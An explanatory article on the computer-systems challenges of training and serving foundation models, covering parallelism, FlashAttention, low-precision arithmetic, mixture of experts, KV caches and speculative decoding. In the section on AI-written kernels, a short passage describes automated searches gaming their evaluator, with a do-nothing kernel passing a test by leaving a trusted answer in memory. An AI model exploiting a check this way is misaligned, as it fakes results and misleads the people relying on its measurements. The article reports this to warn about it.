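# The systems challenges of training and serving foundation models

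## What the 2021 report said about computer systems

A foundation model is a machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The usual example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI trained it in one long run, and users then had it translate, summarise or answer questions by describing the task in ordinary words. The term dates from 2021, when *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, surveyed the field from robotics to law. The report had more than a hundred authors, six of whom wrote Section 4.5, on computer systems: Deepak Narayanan, Trevor Gale, Keshav Santhanam, Omar Khattab, Tianyi Zhang and Matei Zaharia.

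"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" described computer systems as one of the largest bottlenecks in developing these models. Model size was growing much faster than the capacity of the chips that run them. The report argued that engineers could not close the gap by improving one layer at a time. They would have to choose the training algorithm, model, software and hardware together so that each suits the others, an approach the report called co-design.

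### What the chip does

A language model is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications. The numbers in the matrices are its parameters, which training adjusts. An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) describe the layout of NVIDIA's GPUs in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*. Each GPU has an array of processing units, which contain both ordinary arithmetic cores and "tensor cores" that multiply small tiles of two matrices in a single instruction. On the H100 chip, one processing unit completes 4,096 operations per clock cycle on its tensor cores and 256 on its ordinary cores. Engineers count this work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on real numbers, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

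The chip has a large, comparatively slow high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a much smaller, faster memory inside the processing units. Numbers have to move from HBM to the faster memory before the cores can use them. The A100, the newest chip covered in the 2021 report, holds up to 80 GB of HBM and peaks at 312 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations a second). *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) gives both figures for the chips in the cluster it describes. The HBM delivers about 2 terabytes a second. Dividing the peak by that rate shows that the chip has to do about 156 operations on every byte it fetches to keep its tensor cores busy.

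Multiplying large matrices easily exceeds that threshold. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices of 16-bit numbers takes $2n^3$ operations and moves at least $6n^2$ bytes, which makes $n/3$ operations per byte. Above a width of about 470, the multiplication is compute-bound, meaning that the rate of arithmetic limits its speed. Adding the same two matrices takes one operation per six bytes at any size, so it is always memory-bound, and a faster tensor core would not help. Most operations in a transformer, the standard design for language models, are memory-bound, according to *FlashAttention* (2022). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that a chip running such operations can appear fully busy on an ordinary usage meter while it completes little arithmetic.

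Attention, the operation at the centre of the transformer, mixes both kinds of work. A language model reads text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. For each token the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token it may look at, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In the notation of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer,

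$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. The two products are matrix multiplications. The table of scores between them, though, has an entry for every pair of tokens, so it grows with the square of the text's length, and the chip does very little arithmetic on each entry.

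### A thousandfold gap

The report plotted two trends on one chart. State-of-the-art language models were growing about tenfold a year, both in parameters and in the arithmetic needed to train them. GPUs, from NVIDIA's P100 through the V100 to the A100, were improving about tenfold in four years. If both trends continue for four years, models grow 10,000-fold and chips improve tenfold, leaving a 1,000-fold gap. More chips, more money, or better use of both must close that gap.

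GPT-3 shows how far beyond one chip the models already were. Training goes in steps. In the forward pass the model predicts each next token in a batch of text. In the backward pass the program works back through the layers to find the gradient, that is, how a small change in each parameter would change the error. An optimiser then adjusts every parameter slightly. The forward pass costs a multiplication and an addition per parameter for each token, and the backward pass costs about twice as much, so for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens the total is roughly

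$$C \approx 6ND.$$

With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives 3.14 × 10²³, or 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days (one such day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for 24 hours). The estimate ignores the attention operation, which is typically less than a tenth of the total. A single A100 running constantly at its peak would need 32 years. Narayanan and colleagues estimate that one V100 would take about 288 years.

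The model also would not fit in one GPU's memory. GPT-3's parameters take 350 GB at two bytes each, and training needs much more memory than that. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) list what training with the common Adam optimiser stores for each parameter: 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for three 32-bit values, which are a copy of the weight and running averages of the gradient and of its square. At 16 bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters need 2.8 TB, which would fill the memory of 35 A100s with 80 GB each.

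Training needs more memory than that, because the backward pass also uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. A formula in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) implies about 275 GB of activations for one 2,048-token sequence through GPT-3, about 70% of it from attention. Even if everything fit on 35 chips, training would take 11 months at peak speed, so finishing in weeks requires hundreds or thousands of chips.

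### Three ways to divide the work

*Data parallelism* puts a copy of the model on each chip. Each copy computes gradients on its own share of the batch, the copies average their gradients over the network, and all of them make the same update. The batch size limits how many copies are useful. A batch of 1,000 sequences can occupy at most 1,000 copies, and each chip has too little to do well before that point. Enlarging the batch helps only up to a point, because very large batches slow learning down. Copying the model also saves no memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that plain data parallelism ran out of memory at 1.4 billion parameters on 32 GB chips. They reduced the memory needed by storing only a slice of the training state on each chip, which fetches the rest when needed. With 64 chips, this cuts the state on each one 64-fold and increases network traffic by about 50%.

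*Pipeline parallelism* divides a model's layers into successive groups, called stages, and puts each stage on a different chip. Each chip passes its activations to the next. To keep the chips busy, engineers split each batch into microbatches that move through the stages one after another. Some chips still sit idle while the pipeline fills at the start of each batch and drains at the end. With $p$ stages and $m$ microbatches, the idle time is $(p-1)/m$ of the ideal computing time. Each stage needs at least one layer, so there can't be more stages than layers.

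*Tensor parallelism* splits individual matrices across chips. Suppose a block multiplies its input by a matrix $A$, applies a simple function to each number and then multiplies by $B$. Each chip holds some columns of $A$ and the matching rows of $B$, does both multiplications on its own, and adds its partial result to those of the other chips. These additions happen twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, for every microbatch. They are practical only over the fast links inside one server, which in 2021 joined eight GPUs, so the size of the server limits how many chips can share a matrix. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model this way across two servers, they got less than 5% of the chips' peak performance.

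Narayanan and colleagues combined the three methods for a model with a trillion parameters. They split each layer across eight GPUs, linked 64 of these groups into a pipeline, and ran six copies of that pipeline, using 3,072 A100 GPUs in total. The model had 128 layers, so the pipeline could have been at most twice as long.

These limits still shape the design of large training runs, but they have changed. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), by Fan, Narayanan (who led the 2021 section) and colleagues, describes training on groups of 72 GPUs joined by fast links, up from 8. The links inside a group carry 900 GB a second per GPU and the network outside it carries 100, so tensor parallelism still stops at the edge of the group. Instead of using a pipeline, each GPU stores a slice of the weights and gathers the rest of a matrix shortly before multiplying by it, while other arithmetic is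 still running. On a 2-trillion-parameter model, throughput per GPU fell by only 2% when the number of GPUs rose from 4,096 to 12,288.

In a test on a shortened version of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model, the same method ran 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast as a tuned pipeline but used 29–48% more memory. Uneven stages slowed the pipeline, and the formula above does not account for them. The last stage had 20% more computation than the average stage, and the first stage spent 29% of each step waiting, compared with 4.5% if the stages had been perfectly balanced.

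### How much of the peak a cluster delivers

The 2021 report said that Megatron, NVIDIA's training software, could reach up to 52% of the theoretical peak of about 3,000 GPUs on a trillion-parameter model. The figure comes from the run just described, in which each A100 sustained 163 teraFLOP/s out of 312. Two of the six authors, Narayanan and Zaharia, had worked on that run.

That share, the utilisation, depends on which operations are counted. To save memory, Narayanan and colleagues discarded most activations and recomputed them with a second forward pass. They counted this repeated arithmetic, which raised the total from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter and token. Without it, the utilisation falls from 52% to about 39%. Later papers mostly use this stricter count. By that measure, *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* reports 56.3% a year later for a trillion-parameter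 model on 512 A100s, without data parallelism.

The figure has not risen steadily in newer runs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 43% and 41% for its models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The company Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips in 21.9 days, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% in steady running and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. Beam is a mixture of experts, a model in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so it uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for any one token. The Olmo models use all of their parameters for every token, which probably explains part of the difference, but the runs differ in too many other ways to say how much.

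Although Reflection's chips ran at only 21% of their peak rate, each did about 470 teraFLOP/s of useful work, nearly four times what an A100 did in the 2021 run. They have about seven times the A100's peak 16-bit rate but less than four times its memory.

Self-reported figures also warrant some suspicion. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, found one job that reported 54% utilisation when the chip's counters showed 26%, because the software had miscounted the model's arithmetic. Across a group of the company's internal clusters, training utilisation averaged about 20% over two weeks, compared with the 35–50% the researchers consider healthy.

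Utilisation also excludes the time a cluster loses to breakdowns. Reflection's run recovered from 103 interruptions, and only 77% of its 21.9 days went into training steps that were kept in the final model, although the company used the cluster for other purposes during some of the remaining time.

### Four requests

Running every chip at its full peak, rather than at 39% of it, would make the same arithmetic only 2.6 times faster, which is far short of the thousandfold gap. The rest has to come from more or better chips, or from changing the arithmetic. This is the strongest reason for the report's first request, co-design, although the report does not use these numbers to argue for it. It does say that many of the ways to speed up training dramatically alter the semantics of the computation.

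A *semantics-preserving* optimisation leaves the mathematical result the same, apart from rounding. The three kinds of parallelism above qualify, as long as the pipeline drains before each update. A *semantics-altering* optimisation changes what the machine computes. For example, if the pipeline never drains, the idle time disappears, but some microbatches are processed with out-of-date weights, and experiments are needed to check whether the model learns as well. The report's other examples include low-precision arithmetic, matrices made mostly of zeros, and models that retrieve facts from an external store of text. Systems engineers cannot judge such changes on their own, because the changes may reduce accuracy.

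Co-design can also be mundane. Reflection's engineers found that the attention software for their new chips gave an error at the width they had chosen for Beam's attention heads. They halved the width, saw no loss of quality in their experiments, and kept the narrower heads.

The second request was for software that finds good combinations of optimisations automatically. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, the methods interact, and trial and error on thousands of GPUs is very expensive. Narayanan and colleagues had found that a poor mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve throughput, and they offered rules of thumb in place of a search. By 2021 there were tools that searched among semantics-preserving optimisations, which can be compared by timing a step. Optimisations that change the training semantics can also change the number of steps needed. For example, a change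 that makes each step 30% faster but requires 40% more steps lengthens the run by 8%. The report therefore called for tools that minimise the time needed to reach a given accuracy, and said this would probably require close work between systems and machine-learning specialists.

The report's third request was for new ways of sharing and running models. Many models are adapted from the same original and share most of its parameters. Ten separate copies of GPT-3 would fill 3.5 terabytes. If adaptation leaves the original weights unchanged, ten adapted models need only one copy of those weights plus ten small additions, and the chip can process requests for all ten together. No system of the time let a programmer declare that two models share a part. The report suggested that a record of each model's ancestry would also help with debugging, since an error might come from the original or from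 the adaptation. It also raised the possibility of training on volunteers' computers over the internet.

Finally, the report called for affordable deployment. Many applications need quick, cheap answers, but GPT-3's weights alone occupy five A100s. To cut the cost of answering, the report pointed to methods for shrinking a trained model. Researchers had first developed these for much smaller models on devices such as phones, but data centres now needed them too. The report also called for automated monitoring of models and data in production, because people cannot inspect models of this size by hand.

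## Fitting the training computation to the chip

### Exact attention with less memory traffic

*FlashAttention* (Dao et al., 2022) makes attention several times faster without changing its result. It does slightly more arithmetic than the ordinary method but saves time by moving less data.

The ordinary method evaluates the attention formula, $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})V$, where $d is the length of the query, key and value vectors, in steps, each with its own kernel (a small program that runs one operation on the chip). For a text of $N$ tokens, the method multiplies $Q$ by $K^T$ and writes the $N \times N$ table of scores to HBM. Then it reads the table back, applies softmax to each row and writes out a table of weights of the same size. Finally, it reads the weights and multiplies them by $V$. In GPT-2, where $N$ is 1,024 and $d$ is 64, each table is 16 times as large as $Q$, $K$ or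 $V$.

FlashAttention does everything in one kernel and never writes either table to HBM. It uses tiling, which means it cuts $Q$, $K$ and $V$ into blocks that fit in the fast memory inside the processing units and works through the keys one block at a time. Softmax complicates tiling because each weight is an exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials in its row. To avoid overflow, programs also subtract the row's largest score from every score before taking exponentials. After one block, the kernel has neither the final sum nor the final maximum.

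It therefore keeps a running maximum $m$ and a running sum $\ell$, and corrects both when a new block of scores $x_j$ arrives:

$$m' = \max(m, \max_j x_j), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{x_j-m'}.$$

Suppose a row has the scores 1 and 2 in its first block and 3 in its second. After the first block, the maximum is 2 and the sum is $e^{-1} + e^{0} = 1.368$. The second block raises the maximum to 3, so the old exponentials are too large by a factor of $e$. Multiplying 1.368 by $1/e$ gives 0.503, and adding $e^0 = 1$ for the new score gives 1.503. Summing over all three scores at once, $e^{-2} + e^{-1} + e^{0}$, gives the same value. The kernel applies the same correction to the partly summed output, so the result is exact apart from rounding. For the backward pass, it stores only $m$ and $\ell$ for each row and recomputes the weights block by block.

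The ordinary method's HBM traffic is of order $Nd + N^2$, and FlashAttention's is of order $N^2d^2/M$, where $M$ is the number of values that fit in on-chip memory. With $d = 64$ and 100 KB of on-chip memory, $d^2$ is 4,096 and $M$ is about 50,000 16-bit numbers, so $d^2/M$ is about 0.08. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can improve on this order for every size of on-chip memory.

In the forward and backward passes of GPT-2's attention on an A100, HBM traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although the arithmetic rose by 13%. Training whole models sped up less. BERT-large, an older language model, trained 15% faster than the existing speed record. GPT-2 trained three times as fast as with a popular library, probably a weaker baseline than the BERT-large record.

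Other researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it, which changes what is computed. Many of their methods reduced the arithmetic but ran no faster, because the researchers had ignored memory traffic. In Dao and colleagues' tests, some approximations were faster than the exact kernel only on texts longer than about 1,000 tokens. So Bommasani and colleagues were right that many dramatic speed-ups alter the computation, but in 2021 a large speed-up was still possible without altering it.

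### Versions 2 to 4

Each later version dealt with whatever had become the slowest part. FlashAttention-2 (2023) split long texts among more processing units so that fewer sat idle. FlashAttention-3 (2024), written for the H100, overlapped softmax with matrix multiplication and added an 8-bit mode. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that this mode's numerical error is 2.6 times smaller than a baseline 8-bit version's.

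NVIDIA's B200 changed the balance again. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, March 2026) starts from the observation that only part of the chip had improved. From the H100 to the B200, the peak 16-bit rate of the tensor cores rose from 1 to 2.25 petaFLOP/s, but each processing unit still computed 16 exponentials per clock cycle, and its fast shared memory still delivered 128 bytes per cycle.

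For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, with $d = 128$, the two matrix multiplications need $4 \times 128^3$ operations, which take 1,024 cycles at the B200's 8,192 operations per cycle. The tile's $128^2$ exponentials, at 16 per cycle, also take 1,024 cycles. On an H100 the multiplications would take twice as long, leaving plenty of time to compute the exponentials while they run. On a B200 any exponential that does not overlap with a multiplication delays the tensor cores. In the backward pass the bottleneck is shared memory access, which takes 3,328 cycles, compared with 2,560 for the multiplications.

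Zadouri and colleagues made four main changes:

- The kernel alternates between two tiles of queries, doing softmax on one while the tensor cores multiply the other.
- It computes 10–25% of the exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic cores. To find $2^{-1.6}$, for instance, it splits the number into $2^{-2} \times 2^{0.4}$. The whole power only changes the exponent bits of the stored number, and a cubic polynomial approximates the rest. The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times that of the hardware unit, but rounding the result to 16 bits adds a far larger error in either case.
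- It skips most corrections of the running sum, and rescales only when the maximum has risen enough to change the scale by a factor of more than 256. In the example above it would go on subtracting 2 and reach a sum of 4.086 instead of 1.503. The weights come out the same, because every exponential is larger by the same factor.
- In the backward pass, two thread blocks (groups of threads that run together) share each multiplication, and each loads only half of one matrix. This cuts the shared-memory time to 2,688 cycles, still 5% more than the multiplications need.

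*FlashAttention-4* reports a top speed of 1,613 teraFLOP/s on the B200; the developers' blog post gives 1,605, or 71% of the chip's peak. The kernel is up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library, and up to 2.7 times as fast as one written in Triton, a higher-level language for GPU programming. FlashAttention-3 could not serve as a baseline because it does not run on the B200. NVIDIA has since adopted many of the techniques, and newer versions of cuDNN are about as fast. The 71% is a best case for one operation, and whole training runs achieve a much lower percentage of peak.

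NVIDIA's B300 and GB300 chips compute exponentials twice as fast, so the bottleneck has moved again. In October 2026, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) tried another change on the original Blackwell design, replacing the running maximum with a fixed value taken from the first block of keys and recomputing if that value fails a numerical check.

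All this tuning puts research on alternatives at a disadvantage. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) discusses the "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds partly because it happens to suit existing chips and software. Some of the best kernel programmers have spent years optimizing attention, and a rival method would start without that work.

### Fewer bits per number

Storing a number in half as many bits halves the memory it takes and the time needed to move it. If the chip supports the shorter format, the arithmetic usually runs about twice as fast too. However, rounding can erase small changes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is 1 + 1/128, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1 again, however often the program repeats it. Since training consists of many small adjustments, the optimiser usually applies them to a 32-bit copy of each weight, and the program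 uses the shorter version only for multiplication.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It stores its experts' weights in just 4 bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each group of 32 weights also shares a scale.

The model adapts to this rounding late in training, after the main run on general text. At each step the program rounds the 32-bit weights to 4 bits, converts them to 8 bits and uses the 8-bit values in its multiplications. It then applies the resulting gradients to the 32-bit weights as if no rounding had happened. DeepSeek found that converting its weights from 4 to 8 bits loses no information, so it could reuse its existing 8-bit training software.

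Four-bit weights take about half the memory of 8-bit ones, so the chip reads less data when the model generates text. They do not raise the peak rate of arithmetic, because current chips multiply 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek adopted 4-bit weights anyway and estimates that future hardware could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently, though such hardware may not be built.

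DeepSeek's most specific figure on the effect of using fewer bits comes from another part of the model, which chooses the earlier tokens that attention will read. Reducing its scores from 32 to 16 bits made the selection twice as fast, and it still picked 99.7% of the same entries. That percentage measures agreement with the more precise calculation, not the quality of the model's answers. The finished model's benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of 4-bit weights either, because so much else changed from the previous model.

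### Mixture of experts

In each layer of a mixture of experts, a router scores the sub-networks, or experts, for each token and picks the few with the highest scores. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 384 experts per layer, of which each token uses six, plus one expert that every token uses.

Mixtures of experts greatly reduce training arithmetic, because $N$ in the estimate $C \approx 6ND$ now counts only the parameters that a token uses. By this estimate, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have taken 33 times as much if every token had used all 1.6 trillion parameters. The model has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but, by the same estimate, does only about 28% as much arithmetic per token. The 2021 report plotted parameters and training arithmetic rising together, but mixtures of experts have since made it possible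 to add parameters without a proportional increase in arithmetic.

The memory problem remains, because all the experts still have to be stored. They are usually on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips in every layer. DeepSeek wrote a single kernel that overlaps this traffic with the arithmetic.

If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. But forcing an even spread can also reduce quality by sending tokens to experts that suit them less well. As a compromise, DeepSeek adds a small bias to each expert's score and adjusts it after every training step according to how busy the expert has been. The bias affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get. DeepSeek also applies a slight penalty to discourage extreme imbalance within a single text.

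DeepSeek's published comparisons give only limited evidence of how much this sparsity reduces model performance. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active, does clearly worse than V4-Pro on knowledge tests but comes close on reasoning when it can write longer chains of thought. That fits the idea that a model needs many parameters to store facts, but the two models differ in both total and active parameters, so the comparison cannot show which matters.

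### Retrieval and lookup tables

Bommasani and colleagues used retrieval as their case study of successful co-design. A model with retrieval searches a collection of text and reads the relevant passages, so it needs fewer parameters to store facts. Their examples included REALM, RAG and RETRO. In some of these systems, the training signal passes back through the search component, so that component learns which passages help.

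Retrieval is now common, though mostly as a tool that a large model uses while it answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 37.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and 48.2% when it can search the web and run Python, though Python may account for some of the gain. But the model has 1.6 trillion parameters. Retrieval has made such models more capable, but it has not eased the systems problem by keeping them small.

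DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a different kind of external memory, called Engram, which holds learned parameters instead of text passages. Cheng, Tian and colleagues introduced it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), where they argue that a transformer spends its early layers reconstructing familiar names and phrases that it could look up. Engram uses a fixed formula to turn the last few tokens into row numbers, then fetches those rows from large tables. A gate compares the fetched vectors with the model's current state and reduces their influence when they do not fit the context. The tables are trained along with the rest of the model.

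Cheng and colleagues ran a controlled test, moving parameters from experts to tables while holding the total parameters and the arithmetic per token fixed. Models performed best when the tables held 20–25% of the parameters that a token leaves unused. Performance fell when the tables held much more than that, because a table cannot replace computation. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram beat an equally large mixture of experts by 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and by 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The larger gain on reasoning suggests that the tables do more than store facts. Cheng and colleagues think the lookups free the early layers for other work.

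Engram also suits the hardware unusually well. Its row numbers depend only on the input tokens, whereas a router cannot choose experts until the model reaches their layer. The computer can therefore fetch Engram's rows early from main memory, which is much larger and cheaper than HBM. Cheng and colleagues kept a 100-billion-parameter table there and lost less than 3% in speed.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 196 billion Engram parameters in addition to the 552 billion in its main network. The Engram tables take up 189 GiB, according to LMSYS (2026), which describes how the open-source program SGLang runs the model. By DeepSeek's specifications, each token needs 48 rows of 256 numbers, or about 12 kilobytes. DeepSeek removed one small component of the original Engram because its benefit did not justify the extra complexity in the serving software.

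Engram lacks some of what made retrieval attractive, because a row of learned numbers is harder than a text passage to correct or to check as the source of an answer.

### Kernels written by AI

The 2021 report also called for software that would find good optimisations automatically. Language models now do part of this job by writing kernels. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, starts from a working program and an evaluator that scores programs. A language model proposes changes, the system compiles and scores the new versions, and the best correct ones become starting points for the next round, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. In *AVO* (2026), a general coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 proposes the changes, and the baselines are FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN.

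Kernels written with the help of agents can bring modest measured gains over well-tuned software. In *Learning to Formulate* (Ding and Shang, 2026), an agent wrote families of kernels, and a mathematical solver searched them for the fastest version. Complete layers of the language model Qwen3-8B ran 1.075 times as fast as with SGLang on NVIDIA's GB10 chip. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2026 kernel-writing contest on B200 chips, the team's kernels from agents with expert direction outperformed those that agents produced on their own.

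An automatic search optimises whatever the evaluator measures, so it can exploit the evaluator's mistakes. For example, a test might run a trusted kernel first and then reuse the same memory. A new kernel that does nothing could leave the trusted answer in place, pass the test and appear very fast. In *GenAI for Systems*, a survey of more than 275 papers, Tschand, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that generated kernels are fragile and that their measured speeds can mislead. Researchers have responded by testing more configurations and using tools that look for memory errors. Ding and Shang go further and prove some of their kernel families correct, although they checked the GB10 kernels only numerically, on test inputs.

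These systems mostly don't address the choices that Bommasani and colleagues thought hardest. A kernel search needs a reference answer and rejects any program whose output differs too much from it. Ding and Shang let the chip change along with the software. In simulation, this cut the cycles a small model needed in its slowest case to 43% of the reference design's, compared with 93% when only the software changed. But the model stayed the same, and its outputs had to remain within a permitted numerical error. *Coco* (Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that Google is trying out for its chip architects. It helps them set up and interpret simulations, and is meant to halve the time both take.

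Testing a change to the model takes far more computation than testing a change to a kernel. Timing an attention kernel takes milliseconds, whereas each small training run in the Engram experiment took at least 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than a week on one A100 at full peak, and finding the best split required several runs. Automatic search works on choices that change what the model computes when the model is tiny. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), AlphaEvolve redesigned probes, small classifiers that read a larger model's internal activity, and the researchers selected the results by validation error. Even there, performance on measures outside the search lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimising, and the researchers had to debug the evaluation before running a larger search.

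## Serving a trained model cheaply

A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for computation every time someone uses it. Serving also uses chips less efficiently than training, because a language model generates its answer one token at a time and needs all its active parameters for each token.

### Prefill and decode

In the first phase of serving, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the tokens are available at the start, so the chip processes them together and uses each weight it fetches from HBM for hundreds or thousands of tokens. Prefill is therefore usually compute-bound. In the second phase, decode, the model writes the answer. It can't start on a token until it has generated the one before, so with a single user the chip fetches every weight for each token and does only one multiplication and one addition with it.

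An H100 reads from its HBM at 3.35 terabytes a second. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB at 16 bits each, so reading them to generate one token for a single user takes about 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token is 16 billion operations, which take about 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's peak, so the tensor cores are idle more than 99% of the time. Storing the weights in 8 bits would nearly halve the user's wait, whereas faster cores would not help.

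The standard remedy is to batch requests, so that the chip computes the next token for many users in one pass. A hundred users need the same 16 GB read as one, and their arithmetic takes 1.6 milliseconds, less than the 4.8 milliseconds the read takes. The chip then generates about 21,000 tokens a second instead of 210, and nobody waits longer. On these figures, the arithmetic takes as long as the read at about 300 users. Since requests start and finish at different times, serving programs add and remove them after every token instead of waiting for a whole batch to end. Some operators, including DeepSeek, also run prefill and decode on separate machines, so that one user's long prompt does not delay everyone else's answers.

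### The KV cache

Batches of 300 are often impossible, because each user also needs memory that the others can't share. Attention compares the current token with earlier ones, whose keys and values do not change once the model has computed them. The server keeps them in a KV cache so that it need not compute them again. Each layer runs several attention operations side by side, called heads, and the cache takes

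$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

bytes per token, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8 KV heads of size 128. At two bytes per number, that makes 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB, for every token. A thousand users with a thousand tokens each need 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the weights take. The figure would be eight times larger if the model did not already make groups of eight query heads share one set of keys and values.

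The chip also has to read each user's cache at every step. A larger batch lets more users share each read of the weights, but the chip still has to read every user's cache separately, so when conversations are long, the caches make up most of the data it reads.

Early serving programs wasted much of this memory because they typically reserved one continuous stretch for each request, long enough for the longest answer allowed. A request that could have run to 8,000 tokens but stopped at 500 left 94% of its space empty. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released vLLM, an open-source program that divides the memory into blocks of, for example, 16 tokens. It gives a request another block only when the last one is full, and keeps a table of where the blocks are, much as an operating system manages a computer's memory in pages. At most 15 slots per request then go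 unused. Its developers reported two to four times the throughput of earlier systems, with the same results and similar delays.

Blocks also make it easy to share a cache. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a request that opens with the same instructions as an earlier one can reuse the blocks for that part and skip its prefill. This matters a great deal for agents, programs in which a model repeatedly calls tools and reads the results. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to its history. The server processes about 5 million tokens if it rereads the whole history on every call, but only 100,000 if it reuses the cache. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek keeps the long-range part of these caches for at least 72 hours, mostly on solid-state drives.

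Models adapted from the same original can also share its weights, as the 2021 report had requested. The usual method now is LoRA, which leaves an original matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. If $W$ is 8,192 numbers square and the thin matrices are 16 wide, the addition has 0.4% as many parameters as $W$. For a user of adapted model $i$, the server computes

$$Wx + B_i(A_i x).$$

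The first multiplication uses the same $W$ for every adapted model, so requests for different models can go in one batch. In 2023 the research systems Punica and S-LoRA provided kernels for the second term, and S-LoRA could serve thousands of adapters from a single GPU. This largely meets the request, but only for adaptations of this kind. A developer who retrains all the weights still needs a separate copy of the model, and users of different adapters can't share a cached prompt if the adapters alter the keys or values.

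### Speculative decoding

Like batching, speculative decoding puts idle tensor cores to work, but on guesses about one user's next tokens instead of on other users' tokens. A small, fast draft model proposes several tokens, for example four, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. When reading the weights takes most of the time, checking four tokens takes little longer than producing one. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own.

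The check can preserve the large model's probabilities exactly. Suppose the draft model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The program accepts every drafted "dog" and half of the drafted "cats", and replaces each rejected "cat" with "dog". "Cat" then comes out with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and "dog" with 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, the same probabilities the large model gives them.

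If each guess has a chance $a$ of being accepted and the draft model proposes $g$ tokens, the expected number of tokens per pass is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^g = \frac{1-a^{g+1}}{1-a}.$$

The leading 1 is the large model's own token, and each later term is the probability that all the guesses up to that point are accepted. With $a = 0.8$ and $g = 4$, the sum is 3.36 tokens per pass. The speed-up is smaller than that because drafting also takes time. Longer drafts soon stop helping, since even an infinitely long draft would average only five tokens per pass at this acceptance rate.

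Measured values can be lower. Liu and Li (2026), in *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference*, tested the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash on mathematics, programming and general conversation. When the model checked up to eight tokens in a single chain, it accepted 2.39 to 2.84 per pass on average. They then had the draft model keep several alternative continuations, arranged as a tree, so that if one guess was wrong, another branch could still be accepted. The average rose to between 2.83 and 3.41, and throughput rose by up to 18.5%. Beyond a certain number of guesses, throughput levelled off even though the accepted length kept rising.

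Batching and speculative decoding compete for the same spare compute. When the server is busy, checking a drafted token that gets rejected uses compute that could have generated a token for another request. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash therefore has a draft module that proposes five tokens and estimates how likely each is to be accepted. A scheduler uses those estimates and the current load to decide how many to check.

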